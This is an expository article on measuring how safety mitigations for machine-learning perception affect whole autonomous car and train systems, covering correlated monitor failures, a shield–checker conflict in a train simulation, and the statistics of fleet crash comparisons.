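Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a mitigation in a simulated car with the whole control loop running. One network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, another finds the lane, and a controller uses these estimates to steer, brake and accelerate. Rain and fog make both estimates worse.

The correction leaves both networks alone and changes what the controller receives:

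1. Before the drive, the team collects pairs of true states and network outputs under different conditions.
2. It trains another network on these pairs to answer the reverse question, which true states could have produced a given output.
3. During the drive, the software looks up the set of possible states for each new output.
4. If some of those states are dangerous, it passes the riskiest one to the controller in place of the original estimate.

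Suppose the camera network estimates that the car ahead is 40 metres away, and in the collected data the true distance for such estimates ranged from 30 to 44 metres. The controller then acts as if the car were 30 metres away.

The original system left its lane, came too close to the vehicle ahead or otherwise became unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction kept 33 of them (73%) safe, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. The detector's score was the same with and without the correction, so a test of the detector alone would have shown no benefit. This result and the planner that collided less after its detection score fell are good evidence that safety can improve when detector scores do not.

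The 73% comes from only 45 scenarios, so even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. The original system had failed in all 45, so the figure does not measure whether the correction causes problems in scenarios that were safe before. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to gaps in the reverse lookup, where the set did not contain the true state. Experts must also name the conditions that matter, such as weather and light, so an unforeseen condition could leave more such gaps.

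A vehicle that the network misses is harder to correct for than a wrong distance. If "nothing ahead" can mean that the network missed a car, a controller that plans for the riskiest possible state must assume a car is there, so it would brake on every empty road.

### Two monitors and the misses they share

Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that a single network seems unlikely to be reliable enough for most safety-critical uses. They recommend adding safeguards, such as a conventional algorithm that checks the network, several different networks that vote, or a comparison with a map. How much these help depends on whether the components miss the same people.

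Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of a detector's misses. If their failures are independent, both overlook 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the misses. If they catch the same ones, 20% remain and the second monitor adds nothing. More generally, when each monitor overlooks a share p, the share that both overlook is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, the remaining share is already 8%, twice the figure for independence. It can also fall below 4% if each monitor is good at what the other overlooks.

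The car's rule for reacting to alarms matters as much as the monitors. The table assumes that each monitor also raises a false alarm on 5% of good images, and that all failures are independent.

| The car reacts when | Misses left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one monitor, used alone, raises an alarm | 20% | 5% |
| either of two raises an alarm | 4% | 9.8% |
| both of two raise an alarm | 36% | 0.3% |
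| at least two of three raise an alarm | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Two monitors can miss the same people even if their false alarms don't overlap. In the worst case, they would miss all the same people and raise false alarms on entirely different images. The car would then be left with 20% of the misses and 10% false alarms, so the second monitor would add false alarms without catching any more misses.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a voting design for cars. Several different perception networks report objects, and the software considers only those in a "Safe Zone" around the car's path. The car uses an object only if a majority of the networks confirm it. If the networks disagree by more than a set tolerance, a monitor raises a safety flag and the system leaves the inconsistent results out of the combined picture. If only one of three networks detects the woman in the dark coat,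 the majority rule discards that detection, so her safety depends on how the car responds to the flag. If all three miss her, the monitor raises no flag because the networks agree.

Networks described as independent can still make correlated errors. If they were trained on the same images, they may all score the same person too low. A camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, fail for more varied reasons. Darkness harms only the camera, but a parked van hides a child from both. Repeated dropout runs of one network that Henne and colleagues tested gave answers that overlapped almost completely.

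Engineers can measure how often a camera and a lidar miss the same people by testing both on the same pedestrians. Suppose the camera misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians and the lidar misses 400. If the failures were independent, both sensors would miss about 20 of the same people. If they both miss 120, a car that accepts a detection from either sensor misses 1.2% of pedestrians instead of 0.2%. The separate miss rates of 5% and 4% are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only those rates cannot support a claim about the combination.

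### A shield and a checker that got in each other's way

The clearest measurement of two mitigations combined comes from a study of trains. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a driverless train in a shunting yard, where it has to obey signals that a neural network detects in camera images. The network, a version of the widely used detector YOLO, often reports stop signals that aren't there.

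The team added two mitigations. A "safety shield" uses a map of signal locations to ignore detections anywhere else, and stops the train if the network finds no signal at a mapped location. A "certificate checker" rejects a detected signal if conventional image processing cannot find the expected shapes in it.

Each combination went through 500 simulated runs, which ended when the train reached a dangerous situation or could go no further.

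| Shield | Checker | Runs without danger | Distance travelled | False detections passed on | Correct detections passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none |
| no | yes | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| yes | no | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| yes | yes | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |
| yes | all but stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |

The train without either mitigation was perfectly safe because it hardly moved. In every run, it stopped for a false stop signal before it reached a real one. Safety figures should therefore be reported with a measure of progress.

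The checker removed every false detection, but adding it to the shield lowered the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%. With 500 runs each, chance cannot explain a gap that large. If the shield and the checker had worked as independent layers, either of which could prevent the danger, only about 6% of the runs would have been unsafe, instead of the actual 37%.

Gruteser and colleagues found the cause by inspecting individual runs. The network correctly detects a signal that permits the train to pass, so the shield lets the train proceed. When the signal changes to stop, the network detects that too, but the checker fails to confirm the stop signal and rejects the detection, so the train drives past it. Exempting stop signals from the check raised the share of safe runs to 80.4%, close to the figure without a checker, which supports this explanation.

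The percentages don't predict what would happen in a real yard. The team drew images from videos to match the state of the simulation, and at each step there was a 25% chance that something in the yard, such as a signal, would change. These frequent changes probably make this failure more common than in normal operation. The rows can still be compared, because every combination faced the same conditions.

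Engineers could not have predicted the conflict from separate tests of the two mitigations. The checker reduces false alarms by discarding detections, but the shield needs detections to trigger a stop. Temperature scaling disrupted the drone tracker in a similar way.

### An emergency brake with three conditions

SMIRK, the simulated braking system of Borg and colleagues, has a radar, a network and two checks after the network, any of which can prevent braking.

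Suppose the radar reacts to 98% of pedestrians, the network finds 93% of them, the check for unfamiliar images accepts 95% of correct detections and the plausibility check accepts 99%. If these rates are independent, the system reacts correctly in 0.98 × 0.93 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 86%, of images. The team's 7% limit on misses applies to the detector, so the detector could meet it while the whole system failed to react in 14% of images.

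Scattered rejections would do little harm, because the car has 28 images in which to react. Repeatedly rejecting the same person is more serious. The development images showed only adults, so the check may flag a child as unfamiliar in every image, and the system would then discard correct detections of the child until it was too late to stop.

The design makes sense in a car whose driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian, but in a driverless car nobody could make up for the detections the checks remove.

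The code and data are public, so a team could run the same encounters with neither check, with each check alone and with both, and count collisions and needless stops. The comparison would show which effect is larger and whether the two checks reject the same detections.

### Nine images for one person

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a Fraunhofer IKS project that followed the safety lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800. Ceiling cameras in a factory hall have to stop a robot arm when a person comes near, but the arm should keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes.

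The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people labelled in 2,520 test images, or about 25%. The test set deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered by their clothing, so the miss rate in normal work is probably lower. The requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

To close this enormous gap, Kurzidem and colleagues considered combining successive images. If the detector misses a person in each image with a probability of 0.2518, independently, it misses the person in all of nine images with a probability of

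0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004,

which is below 10⁻⁵. They point out that this works only if the samples are independent and there are no systematic errors. Their own examples violate that condition. One is a person bending down to tie a shoe, and another is a person who carries a box that hides most of the body from the camera. Successive images of these people look almost the same.

Suppose the detector misses the same 2% of people in every image, and its other misses are independent. After nine images, it still misses about 2%, which is 2,000 times the required 10⁻⁵. More images would not help, because they only remove the independent misses.

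The calculation also compares the product, which is the probability that one decision fails, with a requirement that limits failures per hour. If the system makes one decision a second while a person stands near the robot, it makes 3,600 decisions an hour and is expected to fail about 0.015 times an hour. Meeting the limit would take 15 independent images per decision.

The team chose several camera views to detect hidden people, and a motion detector that uses no machine learning to detect people in unusual poses. Basing these choices on the failures it found is better than picking from a general list. However, the motion detector would miss some people in unusual poses, such as anyone lying still on the floor, and may stop the robot for moving transport vehicles. A fair test would count both missed people and unnecessary stops.

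Kurzidem and colleagues leave implementing and evaluating the mitigations to the next round of development. The project has measured the detector without them, so the 25% is a baseline for measuring any later improvement.

### A 1% target for a driverless train

The rail project safe.trAIn went further in building a whole system. Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, covers the work from January 2022 to March 2025. Regional trains meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the project did not set a limit per hour. It allowed the system to fail in 1% of the cases where it is needed:

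probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall.

A target like this is much easier to test than a limit per hour. If the system detects all 299 of 299 independent, representative obstacles, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. It is harder to make the obstacles representative of fallen trees, landslides and people in every kind of weather.

The system processes camera and lidar data along several "dissimilar" paths, using both neural networks and conventional algorithms. Its fusion software requires several sensors to detect an object for some decisions and only one for others, which is meant to balance missed objects against false alarms. Other software monitors the result. If two paths each miss 10% of obstacles and one detection is enough, the combined miss rate meets the 1% target when their misses are independent, but a correlation of only 0.1 would raise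 it to 1.9%.

The project compared the abilities of the paths in a matrix and designed the system so that engineers could switch parts on and off. It tested the system in a "virtual test field" on simulated data and on real recordings from a railway site in Berlin, where a train approached dummies of people and cars. This setup could have shown how much each path adds. Meller and colleagues write that the tests measured precision and recall for the whole system, but the final report doesn't give the values or compare results with and without a particular path or monitor.

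Three TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical systems in Germany, assessed the concept and found it plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. Their assessment covers how to prove the system safe and does not show that it meets the target. The project identified 22 safety concerns, and the published example by Schnitzer and colleagues works through three of them.

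Recall also counts an obstacle as detected even if the train cannot stop in time, unless the test specifies a distance. The project set requirements for how far away the system must detect objects of different sizes. A study that Thomas and Conrad cite shows why these requirements matter. Train drivers in the study could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they could not detect the obstacle and react in time. For its comparison with human drivers, the project had used an older estimate that they make an error in 1% of cases. The two figures measure different things, and the gap between them shows how much a driver's performance depends on more than recognising an obstacle.

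If only 30% of obstacles come into view early enough for the train to stop, a detector with 90% recall would avoid 27% of the collisions, and one with 99% recall 29.7%. The second detector misses a tenth as many obstacles as the first, but reduces the remaining collisions by less than 4%. Longer-range sensors could prevent more collisions in this case than a better network.

### When a simulator can stand in for the road

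All of these closed-loop results depend on simulated or staged scenes. Engineers usually judge a simulator by how real its images look, or by whether a network gives the same output for a real scene and its simulated copy. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, argue that matching outputs are not enough. A steering network might choose the right angle on a real road by using the lane markings, but choose the same angle in simulation by using a pattern in the sky. The simulation would then be a poor guide to how the network steers when the real lane markings are worn.

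To compare the reasons behind two outputs, the team searches for a small change to each image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change most are the ones the network depends on, and they form a map. The distance between the real and the simulated image is the average squared difference between their maps, after the maps have been reduced to a coarse grid:

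D = (1/n) Σ (M_real − M_simulated)²,

where n is the number of grid cells. A second version averages the maps over labelled regions such as road, sky and buildings, so that engineers can see which part of the scene has gained or lost influence.

The team took real scenes from KITTI and their copies from Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces the same camera path, and used ten image generators to produce further versions. It then tested a steering network, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. Across the generators, image realism and output agreement were at most weakly and inconsistently related to the similarity of the maps, for all three networks. A generator that ranked well on the usual measures could rank badly on map similarity.

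Safaei and colleagues tested whether their measure can detect a real difference by planting a known one that was not visible in the outputs, and the measure detected it. Researchers used the same safeguard for heatmaps, with planted cues. Safaei and colleagues also tried using the measure to improve a generator, but found no advantage.

The study gives engineers a reason not to rely on output agreement alone when testing a simulator, but no threshold for deciding when to trust one. None of the three networks detects pedestrians, and all the scenes come from one family of datasets. The team describes the search for decisive pixels as noisy and sensitive to its settings, and the measure as a diagnostic tool that cannot certify safety. It still has to be tested whether a smaller distance between the maps leads to better predictions of errors on real roads.

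A simulator can be wrong about the number of collisions and still be right about whether a mitigation reduces it. But this needs checking, because a mitigation may depend on a peculiarity of the simulator. For example, SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images has only been given simulated ones, and real cameras may produce far more variation in familiar scenes. Repeating a few of the simulated encounters on a track with dummies, with and without the mitigation, could show whether the difference has the same sign and a similar size.

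### What fleet crash records can show

Driverless fleets avoid the simulator's problems because they encounter real people. A fleet's crash rate reflects the combined effect of its sensors, networks, monitors, speed limits, remote support and choice of streets, so the rate alone cannot show how much each contributes. It can show that the fleet crashes less often than human drivers if the comparison covers similar roads and counts the same kinds of crash.

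Individual crash reports can reveal failures that averages don't. The robotaxi that ran into the articulated bus, for example, exposed a flaw in how its software tracked vehicles. But crash reports cannot show that a mitigation worked, because nobody files a report on a collision that was prevented.

To isolate one mitigation, an operator could install it in half of its cars, chosen at random, and leave the other half unchanged. For an 80% chance of confirming a difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of crashes needed among the unchanged cars is approximately

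(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²,

where r is the crash rate with the mitigation divided by the rate without it. To confirm a reduction of 30%, r is 0.7 and the operator needs about 148 crashes. At an assumed rate of one crash per million kilometres, each half of the fleet would have to drive 148 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would take about three years.

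Most mitigations would have a smaller effect on total crashes. If perception errors cause one crash in five and a mitigation prevents half of those, total crashes fall by 10%. The operator would then need about 1,490 crashes among the unchanged cars to detect the reduction, and the same fleet would take about 30 years to record that many.

Counting hard braking or near misses would give an answer sooner because they happen more often. But a monitor that catches more missed pedestrians also makes the car brake more, both when it needs to and when it doesn't. An operator would have to review the recordings and separate useful from needless braking before using the count to judge safety.
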